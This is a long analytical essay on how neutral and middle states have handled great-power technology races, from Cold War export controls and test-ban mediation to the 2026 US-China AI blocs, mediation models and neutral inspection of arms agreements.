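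The Swiss invited an American delegation to Bern, and in July 1951 the two sides concluded the Hotz-Linder agreement. Switzerland agreed to cut many of its strategic exports further, from a "normal" to an "essential" level. The agreement was oral, so there was no treaty for parliament to debate or for Moscow to protest. Swiss officials later argued that neutrality applied only to political and military matters.

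The agreement cost Switzerland little, except in machinery. Swiss trade with the Soviet Union had been falling since 1949, and in 1952 Swiss exporters did not even fill their reduced quotas. The Swiss government ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its embargo, but still restricted trade more tightly than the Soviets thought fair.

### Finland and Austria

Western governments were more careful with Finland and Austria. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. Finland bordered the Soviet Union, owed it war reparations until 1952 and sold a fifth to a quarter of its exports to communist countries. Strict controls might have damaged both economies, strengthened the local communist parties and pushed the two countries toward the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members therefore let them buy what they needed for normal peacetime use and checked the shipments closely.

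An American screening committee monitored US deliveries in each capital. Austria had set up a joint control system with the Americans as early as 1948, but it could no longer monitor its imports and exports closely after it liberalised its trade in December 1955. Finland made no agreement with Washington, even unofficially. Its officials quietly prevented the re-export of Western goods, but they refused to stop selling Finnish-made tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. CoCom dropped many of these products from its lists in 1954 and 1958, which largely ended the dispute.

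*The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how Finland kept this position into the age of electronics. Companies needed a government permit for every export to the Soviet Union, and the Bank of Finland controlled the payments. The system's stated purpose was to enforce trade quotas and protect Finnish jobs, but officials could also use it to stop embargoed goods without announcing an embargo. In 1981 Finland was the fifth most important exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union, and its trade with the West was growing too.

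In 1979 the Finnish security police believed that substantial amounts of embargoed Western technology were reaching the Soviet Union through Finland. To prevent such leaks, a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments had proposed in 1976 that the United States sell neutral countries only the technology it was also willing to sell to the Soviet Union. This would have treated every neutral country as an adversary for trade purposes. The proposal had little effect at first, but the task force's report became influential in the 1980s.

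| Neutral | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Re-exports of Western strategic goods; most sales of its own strategic goods to the Soviet bloc | Formal independence from CoCom; a few bearing exports |
| Switzerland | Strategic exports above an "essential" level; some machinery sales | An oral agreement that it could end, and most of its trade |
| Austria | Re-exports of Western strategic goods; privacy in its trade with the United States | Western supplies for peacetime use; trade with its eastern neighbours |
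| Finland | Re-exports of Western strategic goods; privacy in its trade with the United States | Sales of its own strategic goods to the Soviet Union; access to both markets |

Neutrality was still profitable. During the Korean War, neutral countries supplied about half of non-communist countries' exports to socialist countries in Europe, and their share was still close to 40% at the end of the decade. Jensen-Eriksen nevertheless concludes that the neutrals failed the test CoCom set them, because they all ended up cooperating with one side's embargo.

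Their cooperation held back only the Soviet side of the arms race. The bargaining over bearings and machine tools did not limit the American nuclear stockpile, which grew from a few hundred warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, holding back the laggard makes everyone safer if the leader uses its longer lead to take precautions, but the United States used much of its lead to build more weapons.

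### G42 drops its Chinese equipment

G42 is the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, which ties the company closely to the state. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials and members of Congress.

In 2023 the United States extended its licensing rules for advanced Nvidia chips to the Gulf. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, under security assurances negotiated with both governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

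The main Emirati AI company had picked a supplier about two years before the Emirates joined Pax Silica in early 2026. The government later signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. By then the company had little Chinese equipment left to give up. The Emirates as a whole kept trading with China, still one of their largest trading partners.

G42 was not forced to do this the way Sweden was. It received chips, money and a powerful partner, and China had no comparable chips to offer. But the chips went to a company that wanted to build more AI, and the exchange included no limit on the pace of American development. Beijing also lost a customer to Washington, so it has a little more reason to fear falling behind.

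Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same chip allowance and still launched its platform on a Chinese open model. American conditions seem stricter about Chinese hardware and who can access the chips than about which models a customer runs.

### Two models switched off

The United States can now cut off some inputs much faster than it could in 1951. Brookings recounts that an export-control directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide until the government lifted the controls. Like SKF, Anthropic ended up restricting more than the government had asked for, though its reason was technical.

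Users in Japan, a founding member of the American group Pax Silica, lost access along with users in Brazil, which belongs to WAICO. The order was therefore not a punishment for neutrality. Joining Pax Silica gave no protection against this kind of cutoff, which weakens one of the main reasons for joining.

A state's exposure to being cut off depends on how it gets its AI. It can lose access within hours to a model that runs on the developer's servers. If a government stops chip exports, the chips already in a foreign data centre keep working, and the buyer loses only future deliveries and support. Nobody can recall an open model once users have downloaded it. A cautious government might therefore use the best American model for most purposes and keep a weaker open one ready for its hospitals and tax office.

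Brookings expects Washington to react if other states, even friendly ones, build shared AI capacity of their own. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules on how customers use rented computing power, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security ties to discourage governments from taking part. South Korea and Japan would find pressure through security ties hardest to resist because they rely on American troops for their defence.

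### The letter about choosing sides

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose between the American and Chinese groups. An American official summed up the message as "you can't have it both ways". The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity, some of which had never joined Pax Silica. Countries that also signed up to China's framework would be excluded from the American coalition, according to the Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*.

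The draft rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" without naming China. Brookings points out that this wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China. It could apply to a coalition of middle powers that shared computing power or tried to stop superintelligence. The rule would then block the kind of grouping that might put pressure on both rivals.

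IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported that in August the department had not sent the letter and could still change it. By mid-November there was no public sign that it had been sent. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had both resisted the idea by late August. Uzbekistan belongs only to the Chinese organisation but wants to cooperate more with the United States.

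In October the State Department publicly took a similar position, saying that a trusted partner cannot also engage substantively in a competing initiative. The word "substantively" presumably allows a state to keep a seat in Shanghai if it does little with it, though Washington would decide what counts as substantive.

No state is known to have left either group since August, and RUSI still counted Kazakhstan in both on 22 October. Washington does not seem to have applied the rule consistently. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, although it was considering joining WAICO and may already have joined. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did Germany, Italy and more than a dozen other participants, so this does not prove that Kazakhstan was penalized.

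The threat may still have worked on governments that had not yet joined anything. Outside observers would not know if a state had quietly decided against joining WAICO. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think countries may be running out of time to choose freely. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, describes her country's position as "very precarious".

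Exclusion is a weak threat by itself. Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment opportunities, but states that signed only the June statement have made a symbolic commitment and have little to lose. Washington could hurt them through its control over chip licences. If it tied those licences to the exclusivity rule, Kazakhstan would have to weigh a seat in WAICO against the 100,000 Nvidia chips planned for Ekibastuz.

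### Pressure from Beijing

China's strongest leverage comes from minerals. It refines about 80% of the world's rare earths and controls 70% of lithium-ion battery production, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment.

In April 2025, during the tariff war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule covered every destination, so manufacturers in countries with no part in the dispute ran short of magnets too. That October, Beijing announced that some goods made abroad would also need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It suspended the October rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States has long claimed similar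 authority over foreign machines that contain American technology, so a company in a neutral country could in principle need permission from both governments for a single sale.

Japan's experience shows that such a dependence takes years to reduce. China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. Japan then financed a mine in Australia, developed substitutes and built up stocks. Over roughly a decade it cut China's share of its rare-earth supply from about 90% to about 60%, so it still relied on China for most of it.

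The Indian Express reports that Beijing is also considering restrictions on overseas use of some leading Chinese models. Copies that foreign users have already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall behind as newer versions appeared. This would gradually weaken the protection of the many states that treat Chinese open models as insurance against an American cutoff.

China is not known to have asked any WAICO member to leave Pax Silica. Its embassy in Washington responded to the draft letter by saying it opposed politicising trade and technology. Letting members belong to both groups suits China because it is still recruiting, and its shortage of chips would make it hard to persuade countries to join exclusively. It could start demanding exclusivity once members depended on Chinese infrastructure.

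China's mineral controls have helped Washington recruit partners. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration called for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions, and several of them have faced Chinese trade pressure. American statements, in turn, give Beijing good reason to want faster progress at home. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, told reporters in December 2025 that the aim was a competitive edge "so steep, so insurmountable" that no adversary could match it.

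### When neutrality holds

A neutral can roughly calculate whether to resist a great power's threat to cut off an input. Let B be what it would lose by giving in, including its trade with the other side and its reputation for impartiality. Let p be the chance that the great power carries out its threat, L the neutral's monthly loss without the input, and m the number of months until a replacement arrives. Resisting is better if B is larger than p × L × m. The numbers below are invented.

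| Situation | B | p | L | m | Expected loss from resisting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent neutral | 20 | 0.8 | 2 | 24 | 38.4 | Gives way |
| Another supplier can deliver after 10 months | 20 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 16.0 | Holds out |
| The great power also needs the neutral | 20 | 0.4 | 2 | 24 | 19.2 | Barely holds out |
| The neutral finds savings that reduce its monthly loss | 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 24 | 28.8 | Gives way |
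| A company with another supplier but few sales to the other side | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 16.0 | Gives way |

A neutral state's ability to resist this pressure depends most on whether it has another supplier. Sweden and Switzerland had no good replacement for American goods in 1951, when much of Western Europe was still rebuilding and CoCom's members were coordinating their exports. States today can replace American models with Chinese open models much more easily than they can replace American chips with Chinese ones.

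Being useful to both sides protected Finland, because Western governments feared that treating it harshly would drive it toward Moscow. Yugoslavia benefited even more. After it broke with the Soviet bloc in 1948, the United States, Britain and France wanted it to withstand Soviet pressure, and by 1951 they had lifted most of their restrictions on trade with it. Kazakhstan's minerals and location may explain why Washington has so far only drafted a letter.

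A state's ability to withstand pressure matters less if it has little to gain by resisting. Switzerland could have endured some hardship, but its trade with the Eastern bloc was small and shrinking. Ireland traded so little with communist countries that its politicians could use restrictions to prove their anti-communism without much harm to the economy. India has a large market and its own engineers, so it could wait out a dispute more easily than either country, though it would still have trouble replacing advanced chips.

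Domestic consensus determines whether companies hold out along with the government. In the last row of the table, a company gives way where the state as a whole would resist, and the state can prevent that only by compensating the company or forbidding it to comply. People in the Cold War neutral states agreed on the principle of neutrality but much less on how to practise it. Many Finnish industrialists, for example, were strongly anti-communist and wanted closer ties with the West. American pressure pushed them in a direction they already favoured, so it was probably weaker than the neutrals' record suggests.

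The neutrals also bargained separately. Sweden and Switzerland consulted each other but never formed a group, whereas small CoCom members could join forces to block American proposals. Sweden even reported to CoCom its own strategic exports to Finland. Its most useful help came from Denmark and Norway, CoCom members that told it what the committee was discussing.

These conditions favour a state that deals with both sides. They help a state much less if it withholds chips or machines from both to slow the race, because the alternative supplier in the table is usually the other great power. If that power also cuts the state off, the wait for a replacement rises from 10 months back to 24 or more.

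## Mediation: when rivals listen to a third party

A state can mediate if two rivals are willing to listen to it. It doesn't need a chokepoint or a large market, so many more states can mediate than can impose an embargo. Mediation also gives the rivals less reason to retaliate than an embargo does.

Mediators often begin by carrying messages. In 1970 and 1971 Pakistan passed notes between Washington and Beijing, which had no diplomatic relations, and helped Henry Kissinger reach China in secret. A mediator can also put forward a text that neither side could propose without looking weak. Iran refused to negotiate directly with Washington over the Tehran hostage crisis, so the two governments settled it in January 1981 by each accepting declarations that Algeria issued. Mediators find it hardest to supply information that one rival would dismiss if it came from the other, such as a warning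 that the other side won't back down or an assurance that it will keep its word.

### Why a peacemaker is not believed

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that the British would fight if negotiations failed. Galtieri replied that they would not. Britain did fight, and retook the islands in June.

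In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Andrew Kydd uses this failure to explain when warnings work. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have had reason to say that the British would fight even if he doubted it. Kydd argues, more surprisingly, that a mediator who favours neither side and wants only peace has the same problem.

In his model, two players divide something worth 1. Player 1 holds 0.6 of it and is content. Player 2 holds 0.4 and may be willing to fight for more. If they fight, player 1 has a 40% chance of winning everything, and fighting costs it 0.3. Player 2's cost of fighting is secret and could be anything from 0 to 0.4. There is an even chance that it is below 0.2, in which case player 2 would rather fight than accept its present share. Player 1 makes one offer, and player 2 either accepts it or goes to war.

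The mediator has a hint about player 2 that is right 60% of the time. The table shows the results of Kydd's formulas, using the values from his own illustrations, if player 1 believes the mediator.

| The mediator's hint about player 2 | What the mediator says | Player 1's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will probably back down | It will probably back down | 0.50 | 20% |
| It will probably back down | It will probably fight | 0.58 | 3% |
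| It will probably fight | It will probably fight | 0.58 | 5% |
| It will probably fight | It will probably back down | 0.50 | 30% |
| No mediator | Nothing | 0.55 | 12.5% |

A mediator who only wants to avoid war will say that player 2 is ready to fight, whatever the hint, because the larger offer always makes war less likely. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the mediator and offers 0.55 as before.

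Player 1 will believe such a warning only from a mediator that also wants to keep the concession small. With these numbers, if the mediator would also lose 0.3 from war, it must care about player 1's share at least 78% as much as player 1 does. If it cared more than about 138% as much, it would hide a real danger to avoid a concession. The required bias is proportional to the mediator's own loss from war, so a mediator that would lose a tenth as much needs a tenth of the bias.

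Kydd's example of successful mediation is the Kosovo war of 1999. The Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade when NATO was thought to be preparing a ground invasion, and Russian officials told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat seriously. Russia was Serbia's friend, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Milošević's side and that the threat of invasion mattered.

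Honest information does not always make war less likely, even in the model. The two hints in the table are equally common, so an honest and trusted mediator leaves the average risk at 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. Player 1 still gains a little because it makes its larger offer when that offer is more likely to be needed. If player 2's cost could be as high as 0.6, the mediator would lower the average risk from 25% to about 22%. Kydd cites a study that found governments and rebels in civil wars were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator, but real mediators also offer money and guarantees, which the model leaves out.

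Suppose someone has to convince Washington that China will abandon an AI agreement unless the United States relaxes its chip controls. By Kydd's reasoning, Japan or Britain could deliver that message more convincingly than Switzerland, because both want the American side to keep its lead. A similar warning to Beijing might have to come from Russia or Pakistan. Neutrality makes a mediator less credible here, and so does fear of the race itself. A government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would see failed talks as a disaster, so both rivals would expect it to say whatever might produce a deal.

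### When a mediator can build trust

Rivals can also fail to cooperate because each suspects the other will cheat. Katzke and Futerman see this trust dilemma in the AI race, where both sides would hold back if each could count on the other to do the same. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) models a mediator who has some private knowledge of how the two sides behaved in the past and can therefore vouch for a government or warn against it.

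A mediator's word is useful only if the mediator would sometimes give a warning. Kydd shows that in a single negotiation this requires a mediator that is "exploitation averse", meaning it prefers no deal to a deal on which either side cheats. In the invented example below, the mediator assigns a value of 1 to an agreement that both sides keep and 0 to no agreement. If it vouches for a government, the other side holds back, and if it warns, there is no agreement.

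| Mediator | Value it puts on cheating by this government | Payoff from vouching if the government is 90% likely to comply | Payoff if it is 30% likely to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only an agreement | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Favours this government | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Dislikes cheating by either side | −1 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

A mediator always gets 0 for giving a warning. The first two mediators therefore vouch for the government even when they think it will probably cheat, so their assurances give the other side no useful information. Only the third would warn the other side about a government that is 30% likely to comply, so the other side can rely on the third mediator's assurances.

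Kydd (2006) sets three conditions for a mediator to be credible in a one-off negotiation. The mediator must care about the issue in dispute, prefer a moderate outcome, and not stand to lose too much from conflict. Bias helped a mediator deliver a warning in the 2003 model, but a biased mediator is not credible when it has to reassure both sides.

A mediator that expects to be needed again has a reason to be honest, even when it is slightly biased or indifferent to the issue, if vouching for a cheat would lose it all future work. Kydd gives the example of private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of breaking contracts. Scandinavian countries, which mediate often, could protect a national reputation in the same way. Bill Clinton had much less to lose at Camp David in 2000 because his presidency was nearly over, and success would have brought him a huge reward.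 A strongly biased mediator will lie even if it loses its reputation by doing so.

These conditions suggest which states could reassure Washington and Beijing about an AI agreement. A middle power that fears domination by whichever side wins would be hurt if either cheated, so it comes close to Kydd's ideal mediator. A state that cares only about slowing development might vouch for a government it doubts, since it may prefer one side racing to two. A state that earns money from both rivals may not want an agreement, a possibility Kydd's models rule out by assumption.

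The results of a later model, *Biased Mediation*, are more encouraging for states that lean to one side. In the model, the parties accept a mediator whose bias is not too strong, and it can then promote peace as effectively as an unbiased one. Membership of Pax Silica or WAICO therefore need not disqualify a state from mediating.

### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

The best historical test of mediation by non-aligned states in an arms race is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 that broke down in January 1962. That March, the larger Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee met in Geneva. It had five members from each military alliance, though France stayed away, and eight others: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). People called these eight non-aligned, although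 Brazil and Mexico had a defence treaty with the United States.

The main dispute was over inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. The Soviet government regarded such visits as spying.

On 16 April 1962 the eight presented a joint memorandum proposing to build on national observation stations and have an international commission of scientists assess suspicious events. Each government would have to give the commission the facts it needed, and "could invite" it to visit the site. The memorandum did not settle what would happen if a government did not invite the commission.

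This vagueness made the text easy to accept. The Soviet Union took it as the basis for negotiations and read it as making visits voluntary. The Americans rejected that reading because they thought the duty to supply facts implied a duty to allow inspection, but they also agreed to discuss the memorandum. Neither side wanted to be the one to reject a compromise from eight states whose good opinion both sought.

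The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, a confidential message sent to Washington in May 1962, explains the American delegation's tactics. For four weeks the delegation had focused all its statements on a test ban mainly on the memorandum, while disguising them as "mere tentative explorations" and taking care not to give up any part of the American position. In public, it argued that the two powers disagreed only about what the memorandum meant. The eight did not say which reading was correct because they did not want to be drawn into a quarrel between East and West.

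The telegram also shows that the eight had some influence. The American delegation warned that it would be in a "difficult position" if the Soviets became more flexible and produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum. It advised Washington to mention the memorandum in official statements and to connect any new American proposal to it, "at least superficially". The Americans evidently thought that seeming uninterested would hurt them. If the eight had explained their own text, at least one power would have had to reject it openly, though the eight might then have lost that power's cooperation.

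In November 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution from 37 countries on nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the United States and Britain were among the ten countries that opposed the paragraph calling for all tests to stop by 1 January 1963. The ten members of the Soviet bloc opposed a fallback paragraph, which called for an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, along with a temporary halt to underground tests and assurances that an international scientific commission could detect violations. The resolution as a whole passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions, but testing continued.

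### How the three powers made the treaty

Washington and Moscow spent the following months arguing about how many inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, the Americans came down to seven, and they never agreed on a number. On 15 July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow, without the eight, and within ten days they had agreed on a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. It needed no inspectors, because each power could detect the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory.

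The treaty therefore avoided the problem that the memorandum had tried to solve. The idea of a partial ban did not come from the eight either, since President Dwight Eisenhower had suggested one in 1959, and John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961. Public fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban crisis probably did more to bring the leaders together than anything that happened in Geneva.

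Still, the eight kept both powers talking about the details of a ban when their own negotiations had collapsed. They also helped make refusing to negotiate embarrassing, and the fallback in the UN resolution was close to the 1963 treaty, except that it also included a halt to underground tests. The three powers would most likely have reached the treaty without the eight, perhaps somewhat later. The eight offered a draft and a place to discuss it, but they knew little about how far either power would go, so they could not supply the information on which Kydd's mediators depend.

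Even if the eight deserved full credit for the treaty, it did little to slow the arms race. It ended most radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

### No joint position on non-proliferation

By 1967 the same committee was negotiating a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The eight had submitted joint memoranda before, and on 10 March their deputies met to discuss whether to submit another. *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group* (1967), a diplomatic record of the meeting, describes an argument between Mexico and the United Arab Republic.

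Mexico's delegate, Tello, wanted a minimum common position. He argued that time was running out, because once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a joint draft, nothing in it could be changed. Osman, the delegate of the United Arab Republic, refused. He said that the non-aligned members were neither a bloc nor a sub-committee, and that his government wanted to remain free to state its own views in the full committee, though it might consider a common paper at the end of the year. Tello concluded that they would have to tell their ambassadors there was no agreement.

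His fear was largely justified. The identical drafts that the two superpowers presented that August kept the central bargain, in which five states could have nuclear weapons and everyone else promised not to acquire them. But individual governments won some changes. At the March meeting, Tello had asked for articles on nuclear-free zones and nuclear energy, and Brazil had offered wording on the zones. The final treaty of 1968 protects the right to create such zones and has the stronger provisions on peaceful nuclear energy that Mexico had pressed for. It also obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, though it sets no deadline.

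A government that hedges between the AI blocs today would recognize Osman's objection. States that stay out of a bloc to keep their freedom of action are reluctant to give it up to a group of other non-aligned states. In 1962 the eight could agree partly because their text left the hardest question unresolved. Their interests diverged more over the non-proliferation treaty because it would limit their own actions.

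### South Korea, Singapore and India as brokers

Ha-Chi Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that AI gives other states a new role as intermediaries between the United States and China. Even developers cannot fully explain how large AI models reach their answers, and companies and governments keep the details secret for commercial and military reasons. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without always knowing how the medicines work. Tran thinks that when the two rivals can't believe each other's claims about AI, a technically capable state with trusted institutions can certify systems and translate between the two sets of rules. She calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies three of them.

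South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its defence. After Washington tightened its chip controls in 2022 and 2023, Seoul won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories. The waivers are good evidence that a supplier can bargain for itself, but they settled a dispute between South Korea and the United States, without China as a party. Tran notes that by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers. She also cites the top-tier status South Korea received under the Biden administration's short-lived chip rule.

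Singapore cooperates with different powers on different tasks, and its value as a broker comes from its rules and infrastructure. It published a model framework for AI governance in 2019 and has tried to make its standards compatible with other countries' standards. Much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its cables and data centres, so its certificates are influential in the region. A company can be audited there without publishing its model. In 2025, Singapore brought together American, Chinese and other researchers, who produced a shared list of priorities for safety research.

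According to Tran, India's influence lies in changing what governments think AI policy is for. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion from precaution and security toward development and inclusion, and she finds similar language in later negotiations. This may be a diplomatic achievement, but it is an odd one for a mediator in an arms race, because emphasizing development encourages both sides to deploy more AI.

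No third state brokered an agreement between the United States and China in any of the three cases. Tran describes her study as an initial exploration and does not claim a complete causal theory. Her evidence shows that these states influence standards and how they themselves are treated, which falls short of mediating between the superpowers.

Her central argument also has a gap. Rivals who cannot verify each other's claims need a broker more, but their secrecy also makes them reluctant to show it anything. A Singaporean certificate can show that a company followed its testing procedures, but it could not show Beijing that no American laboratory was training a more dangerous model elsewhere. Whether neutral inspectors could do that is a separate question about access. Singapore does have a reason to be honest that fits Kydd's argument, because its business depends on its reputation, which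 it would lose if it certified a cheat.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

In May 2024, the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva, in neutral Switzerland. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No mediator is known to have helped with the talks or the agreement.

The current dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during economic talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Less than a week later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November, and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz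 (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

In a November speech, Bessent said the planned exchange of testing methods would cover advanced models before their release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The exchange could make development more careful if it affected when companies release their models, but he announced no commitment on release timing.

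Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but the wording is uncertain. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applies the rule to "any military decisions" and then to the launch of a "major military operation", which would cover far fewer cases. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but gives no specific rule for armed forces.

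The two governments also promised further cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries' competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

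No published account of the September agreement or the Shenzhen understanding mentions a role for a third state. American and Chinese officials negotiated in New York, Washington and Shenzhen, and both new arrangements are bilateral. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen, but WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an Associated Press report, listed nuclear arms, Ukraine and the Middle East as the expected topics. Russia also belongs to WAICO, so its presence would be little evidence of neutral mediation.

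A secret go-between remains possible, since the public did not know about Pakistan's messages until Kissinger's trip was over. But Washington and Beijing had no regular diplomatic relations in 1971. By November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year and their finance officials had been talking for months, so they had little need of anyone to carry messages. Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to reject "globalist" regulation of AI, so he is unlikely to welcome a group of outside states into the dialogue.

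Outsiders could still draft terms for the incident channel, which needs a definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting one and a list of what a warning must contain. Either rival might hesitate to propose these, because its choices could reveal what its laboratories had experienced or what it could detect. Singapore, or a small group with members from both blocs, could write a proposal without access to anyone's models. The drafters would have to define the terms and specify who would settle disagreements about them. Otherwise both sides could accept the text and go on disagreeing, as happened over the words "could invite" in 1962.

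## Checking compliance: neutral inspectors and monitoring

Two governments that would both rather hold back can still race because neither can see whether the other has stopped. Inspection reduces the trust each government needs. The table below shows how confident a government must be that its rival will comply before holding back is the better choice. It uses the payoffs from Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma (10 each for shared restraint, 1 each for a race, 0 for a side left behind), with the added assumption that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that both get 1.

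| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed if racing alone is worth 2 | Trust needed if it is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 50% |
| 25% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | 6% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |

Even mediocre inspection helps a lot when the temptation to cheat is strong. But inspectors have to report cheating before the cheater finishes building its AI system, and they have to raise few false alarms. If they had a 10% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest government, and each accusation ended the agreement, the agreement would have only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

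The rivals could inspect each other, as American and Soviet officers did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A neutral inspector is useful when a government would rather show a site to a Swiss engineer than to a rival's officer, who might take its secrets home. The neutral inspector can report whether the government complied and keep the rest confidential, but can't enter a building the host keeps shut or punish a breach. Kydd's argument about mediators also applies here, since an inspector who wants above all else for the agreement to survive will hesitate to report a violation.

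### The Korean armistice commission

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in extra troops or new weapons, but let them replace worn-out equipment piece for piece. It created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance, and defined a neutral state as one whose forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led UN Command chose Switzerland and Sweden as members. North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, which both belonged to the Soviet bloc. Because each side chose two members, the commission had no tie-breaking vote.

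Ten inspection teams stayed at fixed ports of entry, five in North Korea and five in South Korea, and another ten were mobile. The small Swiss and Swedish teams depended on their hosts even for vehicles and radios, while the Poles and Czechoslovaks brought their own. Outsiders could measure very little of what the teams had to count, because cargo such as crated aircraft parts gives off no signal that can be detected from a distance. Geography probably made the checks uneven, because South Korea's heavy weapons arrived by sea or air, whereas North Korea shared more than 1,300 kilometres of land border with China.

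By 1954 the UN Command, Switzerland and Sweden all doubted that the teams were inspecting both halves equally, and South Korean crowds were trying to force their way into the inspectors' compounds. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command told the commission to withdraw its teams from the southern ports, because the United States believed North Korea was rearming out of the inspectors' sight. The teams in the North left within days of those in the South. A year later the UN Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 the United States deployed nuclear-armed missiles and artillery in South Korea.

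The commission still exists, with a few Swiss and Swedish officers at the border, but it has not restrained either side's weapons since 1956. Inspectors are needed most when one side suspects the other of cheating, and when that happened, the commission could not produce evidence that both sides would accept.

### The seismic experts

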